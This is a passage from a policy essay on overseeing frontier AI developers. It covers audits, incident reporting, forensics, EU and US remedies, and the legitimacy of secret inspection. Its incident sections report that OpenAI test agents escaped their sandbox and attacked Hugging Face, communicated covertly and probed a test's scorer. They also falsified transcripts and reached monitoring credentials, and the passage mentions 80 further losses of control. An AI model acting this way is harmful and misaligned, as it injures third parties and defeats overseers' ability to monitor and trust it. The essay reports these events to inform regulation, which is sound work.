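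The comparison describes how existing systems work without measuring which work best, and the paper calls its staffing estimates rough. Even so, its case for public examiners is stronger when a model outperforms the people who assess it. Hardly anyone can then check an audit's conclusions, so a firm that hopes for another contract can give the developer the benefit of every doubt with little risk to its reputation. A public body doesn't need the developer's business, although it may face pressure from politicians. According to the Associated Press, officials recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics because it could expose the staff to such pressure.

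Public bodies also hire slowly and pay less than the companies they examine. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the centre should recruit experts for "tours of duty". This would bring in current knowledge, but the examiners would then return to the industry. Requiring them to wait before joining a company they had examined would reduce this conflict of interest but also the number of applicants.

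Stein and colleagues divide an audit into designing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. A government short of staff could pay private firms to collect most of the evidence but write the critical tests and judge the results itself. The developer would then have less influence over the decisions that outsiders find hardest to check. The government would still need officials who can recognise a weak safety case in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning. A unit of 36 people could probably do this work properly for only a few models at a time.

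## Investigating incidents and ordering changes

A regulator that clears dozens of models will probably clear a dangerous one eventually. It then has to learn that something has gone wrong, find the cause, and make the developer change what it does.

### How a government learns of an incident

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body, so a company's blog post doesn't count. Some laws require developers to report incidents, but these duties can be narrow. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke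 it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's servers but injured nobody, the incident might meet neither definition.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one.

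Victims may be the first to notice an incident, but they usually see only the damage, while employees may know what caused it. SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers, and the EU applies its whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. These protections help only if staff trust them, and California now accuses OpenAI of discouraging its employees from raising safety concerns.

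Lawsuits can also reveal internal documents. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes how evidence from Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman led more than 50 organisations to ask California's attorney general to revisit his 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring. But the evidence came out because Musk had his own dispute with the company, and a government can't rely on such disputes for evidence.

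Companies have often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to lean towards disclosing incidents even when it was unsure they mattered.

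### What an investigator needs preserved

An investigator needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had, what it did with its tools, and what the surrounding software allowed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks this evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of the chips' memory disappear first, because the next request may overwrite them. The model's full prompt is also lost unless the company records it. Logs, document stores and records of tool use last longer but may change or expire. The weights and training data last longest.

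The two researchers also describe what an investigator can reconstruct with each kind of access. Their middle category consists of records of the model's use and includes nothing from inside the network, so it differs from what most evaluators call grey-box access.

| Access | What the investigator can preserve | What the investigator can reconstruct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Conversations, times, and the version name that the company reports | A pattern of harmful behaviour, but seldom its cause | Low |
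| Records of use, without weights | Logs, prompts, tool records, settings, copies of document stores | The order of events, and faults in the software around the model | Medium |
| Weights, training data and training records | Hashes of the weights and data, saved checkpoints | Whether training or a later change to the weights probably caused the behaviour | High |

In one example, a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. An outside regulator can show that the assistant does this repeatedly. The firm can rule out a corrupted entry in its document store by showing that the entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. Only the developer can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The developer therefore often holds the evidence that best explains an incident, and the people harmed can't get access to it. If the developer has since updated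 the model, the regulator may also be testing the wrong version, unless it has an attestation from the time of the incident.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their scheme on a body of real investigations. The Hugging Face case suggests that the scheme does not address the possibility that the AI agents under investigation may have tampered with the records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

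OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards off. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report of 26 August:

- 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert about odd traffic in the research systems. The staff on call traced it to a cyber evaluation and advised that the run need not stop.
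- 5 July. After a second alert, staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- 8 July. Agents reached the public internet by another route.
- 11 to 13 July. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they copied private code and some internal data.
- 16 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
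- 20 July. Following a new alert the day before, OpenAI found stolen login details among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face.
- 21 July. OpenAI told the public.

When OpenAI "knew" depends on whose knowledge counts. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' communication even after the July alert. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about ten days passed between the attack and OpenAI's confirmation. By OpenAI's dates, the company took nearly all of that time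 to notice the connection, so a shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference.

It is less clear when the government knew. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been engaged "since the start", according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He didn't give a date. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* dates his formal investigation and first subpoena to September.

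OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. This work was separate from the two organisations' pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

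The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a much simpler search. The researchers checked this set by tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

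Other limits remained:

- The reviewers could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They could read its written reasoning but couldn't change its instructions and see whether it attacked again.
- Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases that the reviewers found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out better forgeries.
- There was too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not exclude deception.
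- OpenAI set the period under review and could redact anything that was not public. It excluded the adequacy of its safeguards and of its own investigation.

Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They also admit that some of their drafting decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders. A public investigator with the power to compel cooperation would have less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

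Their findings about what the agents did are well supported, because the messages and transcripts largely confirm each other. They explain much less about why training produced such agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators provide some of this access for later models.

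OpenAI's efforts to contain the damage also made the causes harder to find. It wiped and rebuilt compromised machines, which was sensible security but destroys any evidence not copied first. The agents had also reached OpenAI's own security systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions 956 stored secrets that the agents could read, including credentials for the monitoring tool. An investigator would want logs stored somewhere the agents had never been able to write to.

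### Australian websites and the 80 losses of control

The second case concerns Australian government websites, reportedly including a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on such sites in June 2026. The article does not give the dates when OpenAI noticed the access or the Australian government learned of it. The appropriate remedy depends on those dates. If OpenAI noticed in June and waited, it concealed a breach of a government's systems during the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If it noticed only while reviewing old records in the autumn, its monitoring had failed.

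The third case is the lawsuit California Attorney General Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, which CNA calls the first by a state over the cyberattacks. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. It also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

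The figure of 80 incidents has come to sound more alarming as it has been repeated. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", and his office's announcement, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, referred to "at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as serious as the July attack, while others may have involved an agent that ignored a restriction and harmed nobody. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the figure is higher than any OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

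| Case | The company knew | A government knew | The public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First alert on 27 June, link to the attack on 20 July | "Since the start", by Bonta's account | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Australian websites, accessed in June | No date given | No date given | By 16 November |
| More than 80 losses of control | No dates given | Shortly before the lawsuit, from OpenAI | 16 November |

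OpenAI's own report confirms that there were alerts before the attack and that the company decided to resume testing. Bonta also alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it obstructed his investigation. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on any of Bonta's allegations.

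According to the complaint, the subpoenas produced only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, a state with the legal power to demand evidence received far less about the July attack than three researchers obtained by invitation. A subpoena has to specify the evidence sought, so an official can't request the contents of a message board without knowing that it exists.

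### What the European Union can order

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

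Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches, including a refusal to give access or to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer gets access to the documents behind the findings, though only its outside lawyers and experts may see certain documents in full. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, the decision rested on misleading information, or the model's risks change significantly.

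Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the European Commission take interim measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission can keep a model off the market if it finds both an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a prima facie breach of the Act, meaning one that appears to exist on first examination. A developer could object that the Commission gave itself this power in a regulation about procedure, since Articles 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention interim measures.

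The Commission began by sending two sets of formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq. One went to developers it did not name and concerned the security of their models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents came later. A company can be fined for a false or incomplete answer, but a request is not a finding that it broke the law.

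### Would a fine of €1.5 billion be enough?

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion it is

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

A company that resists an order compares the expected fine with the profit it earns by waiting. If *F* is the fine, *q* the chance of having to pay it and *g* the yearly profit that delay protects, the two are equal after *qF*/*g* years. Suppose, for illustration, that the company earns €10 billion of its turnover in the EU and keeps 30% of its sales as profit after running costs.

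| What the company avoids by delaying | Yearly profit at stake | Break-even delay if the maximum fine is certain | Break-even delay if the chance is one in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the EU market | €3 billion | 6 months | about 6 weeks |
| A worldwide pause | €15 billion | about 5 weeks | about 9 days |

The fine would therefore deter a company from ignoring a demand for documents, since answering costs little. It would be a weak deterrent against delaying a recall that the Commission needed a year to enforce, and weaker still if complying meant falling behind a rival. This calculation leaves out harm to the company's reputation, but it also uses the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose.

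An interim ban works better because the company loses its European sales while it argues. But European businesses that had built products on the model would also lose access to it, and the Commission would be acting on preliminary evidence. A sales ban also does nothing about a model that the company never planned to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### American remedies and the federal practices

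Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. However, courts can count violations by the number of people a misleading statement reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at only $1,250 per violation.

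Bonta also has authority under the 2025 restructuring agreement, which required OpenAI to meet security commitments and have an internal committee review each model. A breach of that agreement might be easier to prove than a public nuisance.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 its settlement with the photo app Everalbum required the company to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. The commission could order this without inspecting the weights, but an official who wants to confirm such a deletion has to look for remaining copies.

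No federal law sets out how an AI developer must investigate an accident like the one in July. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA (America's civilian cyber-defence agency) published ten voluntary practices, which National Law Review summarises. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's restrictions or oversight. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. If an outsider tricks the agent into an attack, they treat the attack as instructed, so it falls outside the definition even though the damage may be the same.

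Several of the practices read like a list of what went wrong in the summer:

- Preserve the weights, checkpoints, test environment, logs and blocked tool calls as far as the investigation needs them, and keep the logs where agents can't alter them.
- Have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from outside the family involved in the incident. The METR and Redwood reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol.
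- Before restarting, confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI had blocked some of the agents' routes before it resumed testing on 7 July, and they found another one the next day.
- After making any legally required reports, share details of incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA.

A company that ignores the practices breaks no law, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect them to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. A plaintiff could then ask a developer why it restarted an evaluation without checking that its repairs worked, and saying that nobody had told it to check would be a weak defense. The forecast is plausible, but courts have not tested it yet.

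### Can liability replace inspection?

Some people hope governments can regulate AI companies by results alone, making developers pay for the harm they cause and banning products that prove dangerous. Officials would not need to see the code. Each company knows its own systems best, so it could choose the cheapest way to prevent harm.

A state can sue an AI developer without first-hand knowledge of its systems. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 over the dangers of ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Its ten claims include negligence and strict liability, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". Under strict liability, Florida would not have to prove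 that OpenAI was careless, but it would still have to prove that a defective product caused the harm.

However, outsiders can easily get the facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a press release about a letter from several states, describes the Hugging Face attack as starting when OpenAI "released" an experimental model. OpenAI says that only a few of its staff had used the main model and that the company never intended to release it. Which laws apply could depend on whether the model was released.

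Liability also deters a company only from harm that someone can trace to it. Suppose an accident would cost other people €200 million and the developer could prevent it for €80 million. The developer would save money by preventing it if victims always traced such accidents. But if they traced only one in four, its expected liability would be €50 million, and doing nothing would cost it less. A court could correct this by multiplying the damages by four, but it would need to know that three in four accidents go untraced. Hugging Face identified its attacker only with OpenAI's help, and the public learned of the 80 losses of control only because a state had asked.

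A second weakness is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist, analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A developer worth €500 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a €5 trillion catastrophe than a €500 billion one. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms, but an insurer would want to inspect the company before setting a price.

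The claim is right if it refers only to source code. The investigation of the July attack depended mostly on transcripts, messages and login records. A court could probably settle who did what without reading the training code, but it would need some evidence from inside the company. Liability mostly delays the inspection of that evidence until after the harm, when some of it may be gone.

Officials can ban a model from the market because of what it did in public, but they also have to decide when to lift the ban. They could take the developer's word that it has fixed the fault. To check for themselves, they would have to replay the incident on the repaired system with the original prompts, tools and settings.

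## What makes oversight of a secret system legitimate

Even if a regulator has skilled examiners, full access and the power to recall a model, citizens can still ask what gives it the right to decide for them. Developers face the same question. OpenAI's power over the people Astra affects and the state's power over OpenAI need separate justifications.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines power as one-way control, in which one party can shape another's options, prospects or beliefs and the other can't do the same in return. A developer has such control when it decides what its model will refuse. If OpenAI stopped Astra from answering questions about tenants' rights, every user would lose that source of advice at once, and none of them could vote on the change. Lazar counts setting and enforcing such rules as governing, even when a private company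 does it.

Lazar argues that users' acceptance of the terms of service, which developers can cite in their defense, means little when users have no reasonable alternative. Lazar adds that nobody can accept costs on behalf of others. This second point is especially strong here because Hugging Face never agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its servers. That attack was an injury of the kind courts already deal with, not an act of government. OpenAI's earlier decision about how much danger to accept on everyone else's behalf is the one that needs a political justification.

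The state's power over an AI developer affects the developer's property and customers who may lose a product. It is also the public's main means of controlling the developer. If officials use this power in secret and nobody can check them, citizens depend on both the developer and the state without being able to question either.

For any power, Lazar asks whether its ends are good, whether its holder follows proper procedures, and whether the holder has a right to it. A good safety record answers only the question about ends. Four tests cover the rest:

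| Test | Question for the developer | Question for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by law | Who allowed it to set the level of risk for others? | Which law permits this inspection, and within what limits? |
| Public reasons | Can it defend its thresholds to people who don't profit from them? | Can it openly defend its standards and its reasons for secrecy? |
| A chance to contest | Can people whom the system harms challenge it? | Can the developer resist an excessive demand, and can others object to a lax inspection? |
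| Answerability | Which body can question it and impose consequences? | Which body can do this to the examiners? |

### Authorisation by law

Lazar's argument for authorisation leads to a duty to explain:

1. Power over people conflicts, on its face, with their liberty, their equality with the powerful and their control over their shared life.
2. Good results may outweigh this conflict, but removing it also takes proper procedures and a holder with the right to the power.
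3. Those who govern get that right from the governed, through democratic processes.
4. Authorisation resembles consent. It has little force if people don't know what they are authorising or can't tell whether it still stands.
5. The people who grant a power must therefore be able to find out whether its holder is using it properly.
6. They can find out only if the holder can explain its decisions.

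Lazar illustrates step 4 with a town that appoints 100 litter constables by secret random draw and keeps no record. When a constable orders someone to pick up litter, neither of them can show that the constable has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to grant that authority.

The strongest objection is that results matter more than explanations. A sensible patient prefers a treatment that works for unknown reasons to a weaker one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has safeguards that most uses of power lack: trials measure whether the treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. An AI inspectorate may share the public's interests, but nobody can run a controlled trial to test whether its approvals prevent catastrophes. Lazar's reply is therefore persuasive for the rare, severe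 dangers that matter most, and less so for faults that show up in daily use.

The European Commission's inspection power passes this test fairly easily, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the AI Act in public and Article 92 states the grounds for an evaluation. Cooperation under the American executive order is voluntary, so the order needs less authority. The White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners is harder to defend, since no statute set the grounds or limits for it. States already require permission for reactors and medicines, which can injure people who had no part in the decision. Developers can argue that in a free country a company needs no permission for what the law allows, but that argument is better suited to a spreadsheet program than to products that can cause such injuries.

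Many Americans would probably support such an authorisation for AI. For *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024. It found that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, and 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. Both organisations recruit their panels by random sampling, so the results are a reasonable guide to American opinion at the time, though both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face.

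Public support is different from legitimacy. A survey respondent who favours testing has not said who may enter a company, what they may take or how to withdraw the permission. Majorities sometimes support treating an unpopular company unfairly, and a court ruling can be legitimate even if most people dislike it. People also can't approve or disapprove of a secret inspection they don't know about.

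### Reasons that survive publication

Officials who have legal authority still need reasons that other people can assess. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2018) observes that any automated decision system depends on choices about evidence and values. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing about these choices, yet a democracy needs common rules. Binns proposes that whoever runs such a system should justify it with principles that people can share despite their other disagreements, an idea that political philosophers call public reason. For example, an operator could justify a threshold on the grounds that it protects hospitals from attack, but not on the grounds that it lets the operator launch before a rival.

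People who share a principle may still disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone wants to protect hospitals and develop new medicines, but this doesn't determine how much risk of an attack would justify holding back a model that speeds up drug research. Public reason rules out some bad arguments but doesn't determine the threshold. Lazar thinks it probably matters more that reasons be on the public record, so that people can object to them. He wants an explanation of how a decision came about as well as a justification for it. For example, a regulator could publish a strong justification for approving a model that it actually approved because of pressure from a minister.

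Immanuel Kant proposed a related test in 1795: an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, could not withstand publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the test concerns only the maxim, which may allow the action itself to stay secret. For example, an agency could openly defend the maxim "we withhold working attack methods until companies have repaired the flaw", but could hardly defend "we withhold failed tests so that investors stay calm".

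### Secrets that a public can authorise

*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson 1999) sets out a dilemma for defenders of official secrecy, and *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) develops it. Some policies that citizens want will fail if they are public, but officials can't ask citizens to approve a particular secret without revealing it.

Thompson's solution is to keep the secret but make the decision about secrecy public. Citizens can debate whether police may use unmarked cars without learning which cars are unmarked. Pozen describes the process as three moments in time, and it carries over to AI inspection:

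1. A legislature openly decides which findings examiners may withhold, such as working attack methods.
2. The examiners withhold particular findings under that rule.
3. The public or its representatives later review what the examiners withheld.

The review may come too late. If a file on a model stays closed for ten years, the model may have been out of use for nine years by the time the public can read about it. Secrecy about AI therefore needs much shorter time limits than secrecy about spies usually has. A vague rule is also a problem, because citizens who let officials withhold "sensitive information" leave nearly all the decisions about what to withhold to those officials.

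Pozen's main contribution is to distinguish secrets by their depth. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that officials are withholding something, and deep when a small group of similar officials conceals even its existence. Most cases fall between these extremes, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

Pozen argues that officials can reasonably claim a mandate for a secret if the public authorised that kind of secrecy and can review it afterwards. But nobody outside the group keeping a deep secret can learn about the policy, check it or influence it. The officials also have little reason to believe the public would agree, because asking more people would make the secret shallower. Pozen concludes that a people who authorised such secrecy would be giving up self-government rather than delegating part of it.

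A classified test of a model that the government has named is a fairly shallow secret, because a legislator knows what to ask about. The 80-odd losses of control at OpenAI were a much deeper secret until the company told California about them. Pozen writes about government secrets, but he takes the distinction between shallow and deep secrets from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who developed it for disputes between private parties and considered deep secrets presumptively unjust.

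The best argument for a deep secret is that even a hint of it may be dangerous. If an agency announced that a model had broken a particular encryption method, attackers would know to look for a weakness in that method. Pozen proposes telling more officials without telling everyone. Lawyers from another department, legislators and judges each represent the public in a different way, so including them makes a secret more democratic even if the public never learns of it.

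Secret rules need more justification than secret facts because people have to follow the rules. *Secret Law* (2018) evaluates such rules by their effects outside government, their novelty and foreseeability, their level of detail, their duration and their depth. The classified American benchmark for "covered" models does badly on the first two criteria because it affects private companies and has no close precedent. It does better on depth because the order that created it is public. Officials could improve it by publishing the level of ability that makes a model covered and keeping only the test questions secret.

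### Contesting decisions and answering for them

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that institutions owe explanations to people who can't easily avoid living under them. To look after their own interests, these people need to know the rules well enough to plan and the basis of a decision well enough to challenge a mistake.

One objection to requiring explanations for the people affected by a decision is that a competent representative could protect them even if they understood nothing about it. Another is that detailed explanations help people game the system. Lazar avoids much of this difficulty by arguing that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, which can receive them through representatives. It works best to explain decisions both to representatives and to the people affected. A parliamentary committee can find out that an automated system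 applies an unlawful rule, but the person who received an incorrect bill is more likely to notice that something is wrong.

In the EU, a developer can contest an inspection in several ways, such as objecting to an expert or going to court. People who think an inspection was too lenient have fewer options. Article 89 of the AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office, and Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority, but neither complaint forces the Office to evaluate the model. The procedure is therefore better at correcting excessive demands than weak ones. A security-cleared advocate assigned to argue for a stricter inspection would partly correct this.

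Answerability requires more than a chance to object. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. METR's role at OpenAI meets only part of this definition. METR can question staff and publish a judgement, but any consequences depend on someone else. The opposite happens when a minister dismisses an official without a hearing, because the official faces consequences without getting to explain their conduct.

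Lindberg objects that this vocabulary of actors and forums renames an old idea and obscures how accountability differs from other limits on power. He also thinks sanctions should not mean only punishment. The distinction between accountability and other limits is useful for AI policy because export controls and competition can limit developers without requiring them to explain anything. But Bovens's three parts remain a practical checklist for a proposed institution, and the consequences can include rewards.

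The forum also needs to be able to impose consequences proportionate to the failure. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but it would hardly do so over one careless inspection. The threat of a budget cut or a second inspection would be more credible.

### May citizens leave the inspection to experts?

No ordinary citizen checks a nuclear plant or reads intelligence files. Supporters of delegation see AI inspection in the same way:

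1. Most citizens can't judge the technical evidence, and some of it is too dangerous to publish.
2. They elect representatives, who define the inspectors' task by law.
3. The inspectors explain their work to these representatives in a secure setting.
4. Representatives can replace inspectors who do badly, and voters can replace representatives.
5. Citizens therefore keep control without seeing the evidence.

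Lazar accepts a version of this argument. He thinks armed forces that use AI owe an explanation to the representatives of the people they defend, but not to the enemy.

The precedents are mixed. In the two cases here, delegation failed for years, but other people could eventually recognise the failure. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency obtained wider inspection rights through the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to secret files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which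 the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

Opponents argue that delegation breaks down when neither citizens nor their representatives can tell whether the experts succeeded. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, makes a closely related argument about governments that rely on algorithms, for example to select taxpayers for an audit. His concern is less that such systems are hidden than that their workings may be too complex for people to understand:

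1. A legitimate decision procedure must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. That reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher adapts David Estlund's objection to rule by the people who know most. Even if experts choose better outcomes, others may reject their rule if they can't understand the reasons for it. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise how a system works, not just know its general purpose. His concern applies to a regulator that uses one AI system to examine another. The official reason for an approval would be that the reviewing model found no problems, and perhaps no official could explain how it reached that result.

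*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to further violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. On this view, an inspection that nobody understood could still be legitimate if it led to no such violations. But opacity also makes violations harder to find, so the public may not know whether any occurred. Danaher concedes that algorithms can produce better and possibly fairer decisions, and that these benefits may outweigh some loss of understanding.

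If legitimate approval required citizens to scrutinise how every system works, hardly any medicine or aircraft could get it. The case for leaving that scrutiny to inspectors is stronger than the case against it wherever someone independent of the inspectors could recognise a failure.

### What superhuman ability changes

Legislators have never been able to check a physicist's calculations, so they rely on other physicists, who can build a reputation by exposing errors. This safeguard fails where a model is superhuman and its work is hard to check, which makes the problem of delegation worse in those fields. If no human can tell whether a security design is sound, a second expert can't expose the first one's error.

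When a secret AI system's results are easy to check, overseeing it mostly raises the old problem of officials having to rely on experts. For example, a legislator who can't read a machine-checked proof can rely on a small checking program that many mathematicians understand.

Even in technically difficult fields, representatives can judge much of an inspection. They can ask whether the examiners had the version that customers use, how many planted faults they caught, and whether anyone overruled them. A legislator can see why it matters if nobody measured the catch rate without knowing anything about neural networks. Lazar likewise holds that the public doesn't need a technical explanation of how a model works if it can learn which rules, evidence and people produced a decision.

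If examiners still can't tell whether a model is safe, what to do next is partly a political choice, and a legislature can make it in advance. A law might allow a model to prove theorems but keep it away from power grids until examiners can assess its work there. Citizens can understand and authorise such a rule, even though they can't check the model. Deciding when they "can't tell" would give the examiners some power, so the law should require them to record their reasons and should allow appeals.

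### Publishing, owning, licensing or halting

Some critics think that oversight behind closed doors can't be repaired and want to replace it by publishing the weights. Anyone could then inspect a model, so citizens would still depend on experts but could compare several analyses instead of trusting one agency. But criminals could use fine-tuning to remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights once strangers have copied them. A company that published Astra's weights would impose that risk on people who had no say. In July 2024 NTIA advised the American government to monitor open weights and not to restrict them yet, but it was considering much weaker models. Publication makes sense for models whose dangerous abilities are already widely available, but it leaves the logs and training records hidden.

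Public ownership of an AI developer would entitle the state to the weights and weaken the commercial pressure to launch early. Voters could hold ministers responsible for the result. But the government would be inspecting itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in 1974, largely because of that conflict. Public bodies such as the NSA can also be extremely secretive. A publicly owned developer would need a separate inspectorate at least as much as a private one does.

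Licensing does the most to correct the lack of authorisation, because a company would need permission under a public law before training or releasing a dangerous model. To get permission, the company would have to present a safety case. Small firms might be unable to afford the process, which would protect the companies already in the market. If examiners can't judge the evidence, officials have to approve models on trust or refuse them all, so licensing is useful only with a rule for uncertain cases.

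A halt is the simplest such rule. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. These conditions correspond roughly to feasibility and legitimacy. Supporters argue that nobody may impose a potentially catastrophic risk that nobody can assess. Opponents reply that a halt would lead to deaths if it delayed cures, and that it would reward countries or companies that cheat. Enforcing a halt would also require inspectors in data centres, so oversight would still be needed. The argument is strongest for halting the training of systems well beyond those that examiners can assess, and much weaker for halting all use of present models.

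### Full access and the power of the state

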